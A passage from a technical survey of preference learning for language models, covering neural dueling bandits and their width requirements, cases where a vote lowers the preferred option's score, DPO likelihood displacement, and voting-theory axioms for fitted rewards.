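and training changes only the weight vectors w_j. To change a score by 1, it is enough to move each w_j by about 1/√m, because the small effects of m units add up. The score is nonlinear in w_j only where w_j · x crosses zero and the unit switches on or off. Such a small move switches only about one unit in √m, and together these units add an error of order 1/√m to the score.

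### The neural tangent kernel

The inner product g(x) · g(x′) determines how much a gradient step on one option changes the score of another. With suitable scaling, it approaches a fixed function k(x, x′) as the network gets wider. Jacot and co-authors introduced this function, the neural tangent kernel, in 2018. For a two-layer ReLU network and inputs of length 1, Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, give a formula that simplifies to

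k(x, x′) = (2u/π)(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)/π, where u = x · x′.

The kernel is 2 for identical options, 0.94 for options 60 degrees apart, 0.32 for options at a right angle and 0 for opposite options.

Suppose all scores are 0 and we take one gradient step of size 1 after a vote for a over b. The score of any option x changes by half of k(a, x) − k(b, x). If a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.8, 0.6), the scores of a, b and c change by 0.84, −0.84 and 0.18. With a linear reward on the same vectors, they would change by 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1.

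### Effective dimension

The gradient has one entry per weight, so a bound for linear rewards with d equal to the number of weights would be useless. However, the options may occupy far fewer directions. Let H be the matrix of kernel values between all the options that appear in T rounds with K options each, and let μ_i be its eigenvalues. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, define the effective dimension as

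d̃ = Σ log(1 + μ_i/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ),

where λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights. Eigenvalues far below λ contribute almost nothing.

For example, suppose there are 500 rounds with two new options each, every option has a kernel value of 1 with itself, and λ = 1. If the 1,000 options lie almost exactly along 10 orthogonal directions, with 100 on each, the effective dimension is 6.7. If all 1,000 are orthogonal, it is 100. Doubling the number of rounds raises the effective dimension from 6.7 to 7.0 in the first case and from 100 to 182 in the second. The effective dimension depends on the options that appear, unlike the eluder dimension, which takes the worst case over all possible options. It can be calculated without any votes.

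### NeuralUCB

In each round, NeuralUCB, an algorithm by Zhou and colleagues, chooses the one option with the highest sum of predicted reward and exploration bonus, then observes that option's numerical reward. The bonus is larger when the option's gradient points in a direction that few earlier choices covered.

The regret of NeuralUCB is of order √(d̃T) · (√d̃ + S), ignoring logarithms, where S is at least √(2rᵀH⁻¹r) and r is the vector of true rewards of all TK options. Zhou and colleagues assume that H is invertible, which is true if no two options are parallel. If the network is also wide enough, some choice of weights in the linear approximation reproduces all TK rewards exactly, so the theorem covers any bounded reward function.

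The drawback of this generality is that S may be large, and the reward hard to learn, when similar options have very different rewards. Suppose two options each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other. Then √(2rᵀH⁻¹r) is about 1.4 if both rewards are 1, but about 10 if one reward is 1 and the other is 0.

### Neural dueling bandits

Verma, Dai and co-authors adapt this approach to votes in *Neural Dueling Bandits*. They assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, the learner first trains the network on all past votes by minimising

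−(1/m) Σ log σ(f(winner; θ) − f(loser; θ)) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The first part is the logistic loss divided by the width m. The second part keeps the weights close to their starting values and the scores finite, even if each pair has only one vote.

The learner then picks the option with the highest score, x₁. As its opponent, it picks the option x₂ that maximises

f(x; θ) + ηw(x, x₁).

The second term favours options whose reward relative to x₁ is still uncertain. As in the linear algorithms, w(x, x′) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z), but here z = (g(x) − g(x′))/√m is a difference between scaled gradients. The matrix V is (λ/γ)I plus the sum of zzᵀ over all past comparisons, where γ is the curvature constant. The multiplier is

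η = (1/γ)√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λ/γ) + 1,

where B plays the same role as S in NeuralUCB.

The definition of d̃ also changes to the logarithm of the determinant of I + (γ/λ) Σ zzᵀ, where the sum includes every pair of options offered in every round. With five options there are ten such pairs per round, although the learner compares only one of them. The authors therefore expect this d̃ to be larger than the one for NeuralUCB.

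Their first theorem bounds the error in reward differences. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every pair on offer in every round t,

|[r(x) − r(x′)] − [f(x; θ) − f(x′; θ)]| ≤ ηw(x, x′) + 2ε,

where ε = C m^(−1/6) √(log m) L³ (t/λ)^(4/3), L is the number of layers and C is a constant. The first term is the usual confidence bound for logistic regression, applied to gradient features. The second covers the difference between the network and its linear approximation.

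### From the error bound to regret

Suppose the network is wide enough that we can ignore ε, and let x* be the best option. By the error bound, x* is better than x₁ by at most its predicted lead over x₁ plus ηw(x*, x₁). The learner chose x₂ to maximise this sum, so the sum is no larger for x* than for x₂. The predicted score of x₂ is no higher than that of x₁, so x* is better than x₁ by at most ηw(x₁, x₂). Applying the error bound again shows that x* is better than x₂ by at most 2ηw(x₁, x₂). The average regret in the round is therefore at most 1.5ηw(x₁, x₂), so a round can have high regret only if the vote is informative.

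The determinant argument from the linear case limits the sum of these w values to order √(d̃T). This gives a total regret of at most

(3/2) η √(2c d̃T) + 1,

where c is an upper limit on the squared length of z. If B and λ stay bounded, the main term is of order d̃√T/γ. Average regret per round then tends to zero only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T, and the theorem does not guarantee that it does. A Thompson sampling version, which draws each option's lead over x₁ at random from a Gaussian distribution, has a bound of the same order.

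The constants matter too. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ is about 0.105. Even if d̃ stayed at 10, c were 1, and we dropped the term with B, the bound for δ = 0.05 would stay above the largest possible regret for the first 17,000 rounds.

### When the effective dimension grows too fast

For ReLU networks with d inputs, the best upper bound Salgia and colleagues cite for the effective dimension is of order T^((d−1)/d), ignoring logarithms. Substituting it into d̃√T gives a regret bound of order T^(3/2 − 1/d), which is linear in T for two inputs and T^1.4 for 10. However, the effective dimension can be much smaller than its upper bound when the options cluster in a few directions.

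NeuralUCB's d̃ can be large when options are spread evenly over many directions. Suppose each of 10,000 rounds offers two new options, whose embeddings are random unit vectors with 768 entries. With the ReLU kernel above and λ = 1, d̃ is about 1,250 because I + H/λ has a large determinant, whereas √T is only 100. About a third of each option's kernel value with itself comes from nonlinear features that it shares with almost no other option, so the kernel acts partly like a model that learns a separate value for each option. Real embeddings are probably less evenly spread, so one would have to calculate d̃ for the data at hand.

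In *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) prove that the bounds for NeuralUCB and neural Thompson sampling can grow at least linearly with T. An eigenvalue of H well above λ increases the effective dimension, while one well below λ hardly affects it but can make S large. This is because, in S², the squared component of the rewards along each eigenvector is divided by the eigenvalue. If the rewards have a component of at least constant size along every eigenvector, each eigenvalue therefore increases either the effective dimension or S, whatever λ is. Their explicit example, a reward vector at 45 degrees to every eigenvector, can exist only when there are two options in total, but their remark that constant components are enough covers larger problems.

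A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion and also covers duels. Suppose each round offers two options that have never appeared before, with rewards set to 0 or 1 by fair coin tosses. Past observations don't help, so every learner's expected regret is 1/4 per round. Any regret bound that holds for all bounded rewards must therefore be at least about T/4 in this case. For rewards that are easier to predict, the regret of these algorithms may be far below their bounds.

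### Online regression instead of confidence bounds

Deb and colleagues propose NeuSquareCB, an algorithm whose regret bound does not include an effective dimension. It updates a wide network after each observed reward and uses the SquareCB rule to turn the network's predictions into choice probabilities. Earlier results on training wide networks would give a regret of order √K · T^(3/4). They claim that adding small random perturbations to the network's output reduces this to order √(KT), even if an adversary chooses the options.

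This theorem cannot hold as generally as stated unless a factor hidden in the notation grows with T. Its assumptions allow any reward function with values between 0 and 1, including the coin-toss rewards. They also require H to have a positive smallest eigenvalue, but this eigenvalue stays constant as T grows if the options are orthogonal. The weak point appears to be the condition that the loss on a single observation rises at a constant rate as the weights move away from a unique minimum. One observation constrains the linearised network in only one direction, and the perturbation adds curvature of only about 1/√m in the others. The theorem also requires a wide network and numerical rewards instead of votes.

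### Removing one factor from the bound

The term d̃√T contains two factors of √d̃, one from the width of the confidence bound and one from the sum of the uncertainties. The first factor arises because the learner's choices depend on random errors in earlier observations. According to Salgia and colleagues, Kassraie and Krause removed this factor in 2022 with the SupNeuralUCB algorithm. The algorithm limits how far choices can depend on earlier results, which allows narrower confidence bounds. The regret falls to order √(d̃T), or T^((2d−1)/(2d)) for ReLU networks with d inputs.

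This is sublinear for every d, but barely. Halving the average regret per round takes about a million times as many rounds with 10 inputs, and 2^1,536 times as many with 768 inputs.

SupNeuralUCB also tends to explore too much in practice. Salgia and colleagues therefore propose NeuralGCB, which has a regret bound of the same order but exploits more often. It sorts past observations into about log T groups by uncertainty and picks a promising option as soon as its reward is certain enough.

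They also replace the ReLU function by its s-th power, max(u, 0)^s, which is smoother for larger s. The regret exponent becomes

(2d + 2s − 3) / (2d + 4s − 4).

For 10 inputs and s = 2, the exponent is 0.875, and halving the average regret takes 256 times as many rounds. As s grows, the exponent approaches 1/2. This improvement requires a stronger assumption, because the kernel of a smoother network represents smoother rewards. Salgia and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to the kernel's function space, with a norm that does not grow with T. This assumption excludes the coin-toss rewards.

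### A fixed list of options

The effective dimension d̃ stays bounded as T grows if the same K options are available in every round. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025) point out in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* that H is then a K × K matrix and that d̃ is at most the larger of K and the largest eigenvalue of H, neither of which depends on T.

If d̃ equals K, the NeuralUCB bound is of order K√T, which is worse than the √(KT) bounds for arms with separate values. The method of Sun, Wang and Xu trains several networks on rewards with added random noise and follows a randomly chosen one in each round. Its bound is of order d̃^(3/2)√T. With 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, as in their experiments, and d̃ still equal to K, √(KT) is about 700, K√T is 5,000 and K^(3/2)√T is about 35,000. The last figure exceeds 10,000, the largest possible regret if rewards lie between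 0 and 1.

As with linear rewards, sharing parameters improves on the √(KT) bound only when d̃ is below √K, which is about 7 for 50 options. Language-model responses rarely form a fixed list of options.

### How wide the network must be

The linear approximation adds the error ε to every reward difference. The total effect on regret stays small only if ε is at most about 1/T in every round. Since ε is of order m^(−1/6) T^(4/3), the width m must be at least of order T^14.

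Oh and colleagues reduce this to T^6. Their algorithm measures uncertainty using only the features that enter the last layer, and they assume the reward is linear in some unknown feature map with as many outputs as inputs. With numerical rewards, least squares gives an explicit formula for the last layer's parameters, so their size is easy to bound. The logistic loss has no such formula, so Oh and colleagues start with a rough bound and tighten it repeatedly.

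The table uses the requirements that Oh and colleagues list, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Width | Width for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Rewards | T^7 | 10^21 |
| Last-layer exploration | Rewards | T^3 | 10^9 |
| Neural dueling bandits | Votes | T^14 | 10^42 |
| Last-layer exploration, Oh and colleagues | Votes | T^6 | 10^18 |

A single matrix connecting two hidden layers of width 10^18 would have 10^36 weights, while OpenAI's entire reward model for InstructGPT has 6 billion. At a realistic width, the error bound is too large to be useful. With 50 units per layer, 1,000 rounds and λ = 1, the formula for ε gives about 10,000 before multiplying by C and L³, but two rewards can differ by at most 2.

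The exploration bonus is also hard to calculate because the matrix V has one row and one column for each weight. For a model with 6 billion weights, V would have 3.6 × 10^19 entries. Using only the last layer's weights avoids a matrix of this size.

### Why such a network learns no new features

In the proof for neural dueling bandits, the distance between the trained weights θ and the initial weights θ₀ is at most 2√(t/(mλ)) after t rounds, where m is the network's width and λ is the regularization parameter. This bound shrinks as the network gets wider. Scores can still change because the length of the gradient grows as √m, but the gradient hardly changes during training. With a width of 10^42, 1,000 rounds and λ = 1, its relative change is about one part in 100,000, ignoring constants and the number of layers. Since the gradient supplies the network's features, the features after training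 are almost the same as the random ones at the start.

As a result, votes cannot change which options the network treats as similar. The ReLU kernel above depends only on the angle between two embeddings, so two responses with nearly the same embedding keep a high kernel value however people vote. The linear model can still assign them different scores, but only with a large change in the weights, which makes B large.

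Fixed features can also require more data than learned ones. Suppose the reward is (v · x)² for an unknown vector v with 768 entries. A network that learns features could align its hidden units with v, so it would have to estimate only 768 numbers, whereas the kernel treats the coefficients of all 295,296 products of two inputs as separate unknowns.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a version of NeuralUCB that fits only the linear approximation at θ₀. Its regret bound is comparable, but they expect it to perform worse in practice because earlier work on supervised learning suggests that the neural tangent kernel does not capture everything a network can represent. NeuralUCB itself recalculates the gradients during training, but its proof relies on them staying close to their initial values, so the proof cannot explain any advantage from learning better features.

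### Experiments with small networks

The experiments use networks far narrower than the theorems require.

| Experiment | Feedback | Options per round | Units per hidden layer | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Dueling Bandits* | Votes | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Salgia and colleagues, synthetic data | Rewards | 4 | 20 or 30 | 10 |
| Deb and colleagues | Rewards | One per class | 100 | 20 |
| Sun, Wang and Xu | Rewards | 50 | 20 | 50 |

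Verma, Dai and co-authors tested their algorithms on two artificial rewards with five inputs, 10(v · x)² and cos(3v · x), where v is a random vector. Both algorithms had lower regret than three linear dueling-bandit methods. The linear methods were easy to beat here because both rewards stay the same when x changes sign, so a linear model cannot predict the votes on randomly chosen pairs. Regret rose when the team increased the number of options or inputs from 5 to 25.

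The tested algorithms also differ from those in the theorems. They use gradients at the current weights instead of the initial ones, set the coefficient on the exploration bonus to 1, and retrain the network only every 20 rounds. The squared reward averages about 5.6 and can come close to 250, which breaks the assumption that rewards lie between −1 and 1. These results suggest that a small network with an exploration bonus can work well on simple nonlinear rewards, but they do not test the wide-network theory.

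The other experiments use numerical rewards. In simulations with 10 inputs and 2,000 rounds, NeuralGCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB, neural Thompson sampling and SupNeuralUCB. Regret was also lower with the squared ReLU than with the ordinary one, as the theory predicts. Deb and colleagues turned six classification data sets into bandit problems, with a reward of 1 for the correct class. Every 500 rounds, they increased the share of examples from the class on which the learner had done worst. NeuFastCB, a variant of their algorithm with a logarithmic loss, had the lowest regret on all six data sets, but they ran it without the random perturbation that their theorem requires.

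None of these experiments involves text. *Neural Dueling Bandits* suggests that a language model could generate many responses to a prompt and the paper's algorithm could choose which two to show a labeler. If the reward model were fully fine-tuned, its features would change during training, and the bound on reward differences would no longer apply.

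## When a preference lowers the score of the preferred option

A vote for a over b always raises a's score and lowers b's when each option has its own value, but it can lower both scores when the options share parameters.

### The guarantee for per-option values

*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) studies a family of models that includes the Bradley-Terry model and also allows graded reports, such as a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly someone prefers a to b. Each option has its own score, and a quadratic penalty keeps the scores finite.

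They prove that changing any existing report to favour a more raises a's fitted score. A new report raises a's score exactly when the report favours a more strongly than the current scores predict. A plain win counts as the strongest possible report, which is always stronger than predicted, so it always raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. A graded report in a's favour can have the opposite effect. For example, if reports can take any value between −1 and 1, one version of the model predicts a report of 0.67 when a's score leads by 3, so a new report of 0.5 lowers a's score.

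The guarantee follows from a random walk that moves between compared options and has some chance of stopping at each step. Let N_ij be the probability that a walk starting at i stops at j, which equals N_ji here. Slightly increasing the weight on a vote for a over b changes a's score in proportion to N_aa − N_ab. This difference is positive because a walk from b must reach a before it can stop there, and it may stop elsewhere first.

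### A counterexample with two features

Suppose a has the feature vector (1, 0), b has (2, 1), and a vote for a over b adds φ(a) − φ(b) = (−1, −1) to θ. The table also includes two options not in the vote.

| Option | Features | Change in score | Change with one-hot features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | −1 | +1 |
| b | (2, 1) | −3 | −1 |
| c | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| d | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

The gap between a and b widens by 2 with either set of features, but with the shared features the winner's score falls. In general, the step changes a's score by

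‖φ(a)‖² − φ(a) · φ(b),

which is negative if b's feature vector extends further in a's direction than a's own vector does. The gap always widens, by ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖². If all feature vectors have the same length, a single step also raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, unless the two vectors are identical.

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, use a similar example to show that nonlinearity does not cause the fall in the preferred option's score. The fall can be a sensible inference, although they regard it as a defect. Suppose the features count factual errors and spelling mistakes, and a has one factual error while b has two factual errors and a spelling mistake. A vote for a over b suggests that mistakes are bad, so a's score should fall relative to that of a response with none.

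### Kinds of monotonicity

*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several properties a model might have when someone adds a vote for a over b. Pairwise monotonicity means that a's lead over b does not shrink. Individual monotonicity means that a's score does not fall and b's does not rise. Full pairwise monotonicity means that a's lead over every other option does not shrink, including options not in the vote. If the model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e^score, full pairwise monotonicity also implies that a's probability does not fall.

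Each property can hold locally or globally. It holds locally if it is guaranteed when the added vote has a very small weight and the new minimum of the loss is close to the old one. It holds globally if it is guaranteed for any number of added votes. The table assumes the logistic loss with a quadratic penalty.

| Property after refitting | Per-option values | Linear rewards | Neural rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
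| Pairwise | Global | Global | Local, under conditions |
| Individual | Global | Only with suitable features | No general guarantee |
| Fully pairwise | Global | Only with suitable features | No general guarantee |

For linear rewards, the loss has a single minimum, which moves smoothly as the weight of the new vote grows from 0 to 1. The gap between the preferred option's score and the other option's score never shrinks during this change, so the result for a small change in weight also holds for a full vote.

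### Why the gap still widens in a neural network

The local theorem of Bareilles and colleagues requires scores that change smoothly with the parameters and a smooth loss that always falls as the winner's lead grows. The logistic loss meets the conditions on the loss. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), where z is the winner's lead, fails because it has a kink. The squared loss (1 − z)² fails because it rises once the lead passes 1, so a further vote for a over b would pull a lead of 3 back towards 1.

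Let Q be the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss at its minimum, and g the gradient of the reward difference r(a) − r(b) with respect to the parameters. The theorem assumes that Q is positive definite and g is not zero. If we add the vote with a small weight ε, the implicit function theorem shows how the minimum moves, and the gap changes by approximately

ε α gᵀQ⁻¹g,

where α is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap grows. Both α and gᵀQ⁻¹g are positive, so the gap widens.

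A transformer violates the assumption about Q because some changes to its attention matrices affect no score. A penalty on large weights does not rule out all of these changes, since rotations don't change the size of the weights. Excluding the directions that leave every score unchanged would probably repair the proof. Early stopping is a separate problem, because training ends before it reaches a minimum.

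A second result covers gradient steps and needs no minimum. A small enough step on one vote widens the gap in proportion to ‖g‖². It raises the winner's score if

‖g_a‖² > g_a · g_b,

where g_a and g_b are the gradients of the two scores. This is the linear condition with gradients in place of features. The wide ReLU networks of the previous section satisfy it for inputs of length 1, because every input has its highest kernel value with itself.

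Individual monotonicity after refitting depends on the values M_ij = g_iᵀQ⁻¹g_j, which approximate the covariances between scores, given the data and the penalty. When a is preferred to b, a's score falls if M_ab is greater than M_aa, meaning that b's score tends to move with a's but by more. Evidence that b is worse than a then suggests that both are worse than previously estimated. Bareilles and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a language model satisfies the required inequalities for all possible responses. For any one vote, however, only the two inequalities for that pair have to hold.

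They also trained six Llama models on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using base and instruction-tuned versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. After each gradient step, they recorded how the scores of the chosen and rejected responses changed. Either score could rise or fall. The base models tended to behave more as expected, though not reliably. The experiment confirms that individual monotonicity can fail in practice but gives no failure rate.

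### Likelihood displacement

In DPO, the language model implies a reward for each response, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt, where π is the response's current probability and π_ref is its original probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so training can reduce it even as both responses become less likely, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. For example, if the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.1%, the gap between their log-probabilities grows from 0 to 3.9.

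In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though the loss has decreased. The displacement is benign if equally good responses become more likely instead, and catastrophic if much worse ones do.

The first experiment used statements that call for a one-word answer. Each model was trained briefly on the preferred word, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs.

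| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |

If there is only one prompt and every answer is one word, conflicts between training examples or between the words of a long response cannot cause the preferred option's score to fall.

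### Similar embeddings as an explanation

A language model's last layer is a linear model that scores each possible next word by the inner product of the word's vector with a vector h, which represents the text so far. The two-feature example applies, with h in place of θ. Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (2, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0), and their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. A training step on the preference "No over Never" that changes only h lowers the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Never" by 3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The probabilities become 43% for "No", 3% for "Never" and 54% for "Yes".

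For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let φ(a) be the sum of the vectors that the model computes before each word of the preferred response, and φ(b) the same for the rejected one. The score is

φ(a) · φ(b) − ‖φ(a)‖²,

which is the linear expression for the change in a's score with the sign reversed. The derivation treats the vectors as free parameters and sets several coefficients, which can lie between −2 and 2, to 1.

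Despite these simplifications, the CHES score predicted displacement well. Training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with higher scores reduced the log-probability of the preferred responses more, while training on groups with low scores increased it. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the inner product of their final vectors predicted displacement. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response, because almost all the vectors have positive inner products and a sum over more words is usually longer.

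Displacement can also undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a loss term that rewards high probability for the preferred response also raised them, but by less. Filtering worked only when they kept at most 15% of the pairs, so it requires discarding most of the labels.

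### Later work on displacement

*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that displacement also affects responses in test data. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several earlier studies found that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. These tasks have few correct responses, so when a correct answer loses probability, a wrong one is likely to gain it.

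*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few words whose probability falls sharply, and reduces it with a penalty aimed at those words. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of the distance between two models. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against discarding the pairs that cause displacement. One of the methods it tests, DPOP, adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was originally.

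The reward of a preferred response can fall during training while the response remains more likely than it was at the start. *ACPO* (2026) reports an experiment with a model for images and text in which, under DPO, the reward of chosen responses declined from a peak to about +2 and that of rejected responses reached about −25. If training began at the reference model, as is usual, the chosen reward started at 0, so the chosen responses were still more likely than before training.

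### Linear models that restore monotonicity

Fageot and colleagues (2025) identify features for which linear rewards are individually monotone. Let X be the matrix of inner products between all the options' feature vectors. The features form a diffusion embedding if, for every λ > 0, the inverse of X + λI has no positive entries off the diagonal and each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The random-walk argument for per-option values then applies here too. They compare a vote for a over b to a heat pump that moves heat from b to a. Options similar to a also warm up, but never more than a does.

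Suppose, for example, that a video's score is the sum of a channel value and an individual value, with equal weight. If a and b belong to different channels, a unit step on a vote for a over b raises a by 2, lowers b by 2, and raises every other video on a's channel by 1. If they share a channel, a rises by 1, b falls by 1, and the other videos do not change. This model generalises to videos that nobody has compared and is still monotone.

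The condition is easy to violate. A single numerical feature satisfies it only if all its positive values are equal and all its negative values are equal, so response length, for example, does not. Two overlapping sets of categories can also violate it. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the first three of five options share one category and the last three share another. All five feature vectors have the same norm, so a single gradient step would raise the winner's score. But after certain earlier comparisons, adding a vote for the second option over the third and refitting the model lowers both scores, the third's by about 11 times as much as the second's.

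The diffusion prior, an extra penalty that pulls the scores of similar options together, does not itself restore monotonicity. With only two options, the exact condition is that their feature vectors are identical or that

φ(a) · φ(b) ≤ min(‖φ(a)‖², ‖φ(b)‖²),

however strong this penalty is. The vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1) fail because their inner product is 2 and the smaller squared length is 1.

Giving each option an individual value of weight s, in addition to the shared features, changes a's movement in that example from −1 to s² − 1, so the winner's score rises if s is above 1. Fageot and colleagues prove that large enough individual values guarantee monotonicity for any features and any given weighted comparison graph. But the larger they are relative to the shared features, the less a vote reveals about options that nobody has compared. In tests with random features, monotonicity was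 most likely with many features and few options, whereas sharing parameters reduces the number of comparisons needed mainly with few features and many options.

The accuracy results come only from simulated data. With 25 options and 500 comparisons, a model with individual values and random features had a lower error than a model with either part alone. However, random features often violate the monotonicity condition. A second simulation grouped 20 options into categories, for which the guarantee holds. Adding the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given error. Both simulations fitted the same kind of model that had generated the scores, and neither involved text. For language-model responses, one would have to check the monotonicity condition for every new set of options.

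In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) add direct ratings to pairwise comparisons. Their model treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary option. They prove pairwise monotonicity for any linear features, so a higher rating for option *a* never reduces its lead over the imaginary option. A vote for *a* over *b* can still reduce that lead.

### When only the gap matters

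If a and b are the only candidates, pairwise monotonicity is enough. Lowering the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount is also harmless, whether we pick the highest-scoring response or use a separate reward model in KL-penalised training. In DPO, by contrast, the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so if both compared responses become less likely, others must become more likely.

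With more than two candidates, a vote can harm the person who casts it. Suppose θ is (1, 0.5) in the two-feature example, so that options a, b and c score 1, 2.5 and 0.5. A labeler prefers a to b and b to c. The model initially chooses b. If the labeler honestly votes for a over b, a unit step changes the scores to 0, −0.5 and 0.5, and the model chooses c, the labeler's last choice. Bareilles and colleagues warn that such effects may encourage people to misreport their preferences.

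More votes can correct this error because a linear reward, such as one with θ = (−1.5, 1), can represent the labeler's order. The estimation bound for linear rewards does not require individual monotonicity, so θ̂ still converges to the true parameters if the compared pairs cover both feature directions.

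## Unanimous and majority preferences under a shared reward

The estimation bound for linear rewards assumes that one parameter vector θ* describes everyone's preferences. If labelers disagree because they value different things, no such vector exists, and fitting a single reward combines their preferences, much as an election does.

### Two axioms from voting theory

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats labelers as voters and options as candidates. It tests reward fitting against two requirements from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

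Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers a to b, then a gets a higher reward than b. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward class can produce that ranking, then the fitted reward produces it. No such ranking exists if majority preferences form a cycle.

According to Ge and colleagues, every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality when it can return any ranking of the candidates, but only some satisfy pairwise majority consistency.

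### Per-option values and the Borda ranking

The Borda score of an option is the probability that a random voter prefers it to a random alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a Bradley-Terry model fitted with a separate value for each option ranks the options by this score. They trace the idea to Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and co-authors with restating it for language models. The result assumes unlimited votes, finite fitted rewards, and pairs whose options are drawn independently from the same distribution.

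At the minimum of the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

Borda(a) = average of σ(r(a) − r(z)) over random opponents z.

The right-hand side increases with r(a) and is the same function for every option, so a higher Borda score goes with a higher reward.

The Borda ranking respects unanimity. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to a third option c also prefers a to c. So a does at least as well as b against every other option and beats b directly, which gives a the higher Borda score.

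The fitted reward can still contradict the majority. Suppose three of five voters rank the options a, b, c and the other two rank them b, c, a. Option a wins 60% of its comparisons, and b wins 70% because everyone prefers it to c. The fitted reward of b is about 0.3 above that of a, although a majority puts a first. If c were removed, a would have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues warn that rankings of this kind also depend on how many near-copies of an answer a language model produces.

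If some pairs get far more votes than others, even a model that fits a separate value to each option can violate unanimity. Suppose 80% of voters rank four options *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, another 10% rank them *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, and the last 10% rank them *d*, *c*, *a*, *b*. If nearly all votes compare *a* with *c*, *c* with *d*, and *b* with *d*, the model scores option *a* 2.2 below *c*, *c* 1.4 above *d*, and *b* 2.2 above *d*. Option *b* then scores about 3 more than *a*, although every voter prefers *a* to *b*.

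### A linear reward that contradicts every voter

With linear rewards, balanced comparisons no longer guarantee that both axioms hold. Ge and colleagues prove that minimising the logistic loss can violate both even if every voter has a linear reward, submits a complete ranking, and makes no mistakes. The theorem also covers the hinge loss and most other convex losses. Their construction starts with three options and two kinds of voter.

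Let a, b and c have the feature vectors (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two of three voters have the parameter vector (1, 1) and rank the options a, b, c. The third has (−1, 0) and ranks them in the opposite order, so the voters split two to one on every pair. To match these splits, a Bradley-Terry model would need a reward difference of log 2 (about 0.69) for each pair, but the difference between a and c must equal the sum of the other two. The best fit has a difference of 0.47 between a and b and between b and c, and 0.94 between a and c. The two smaller differences are equal only if the second feature has a coefficient of zero, so the fitted vector is θ = (0.47, 0).

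The two majority voters care about the second feature as much as the first, but their votes show only how they rank the alternatives, not that b is twice as far from c as from a.

We now add a near-copy of each option, so the balance of comparisons hardly changes. The copies of a and b are shifted by (−0.01, 0), and the voters disagree about whether this is an improvement. The copy of c, called c′, is shifted by 0.01 along (−1, 2), which raises its value for all three voters. The table shows the rewards after refitting to all six options.

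| Option | Features | Value to the two voters | Value to the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

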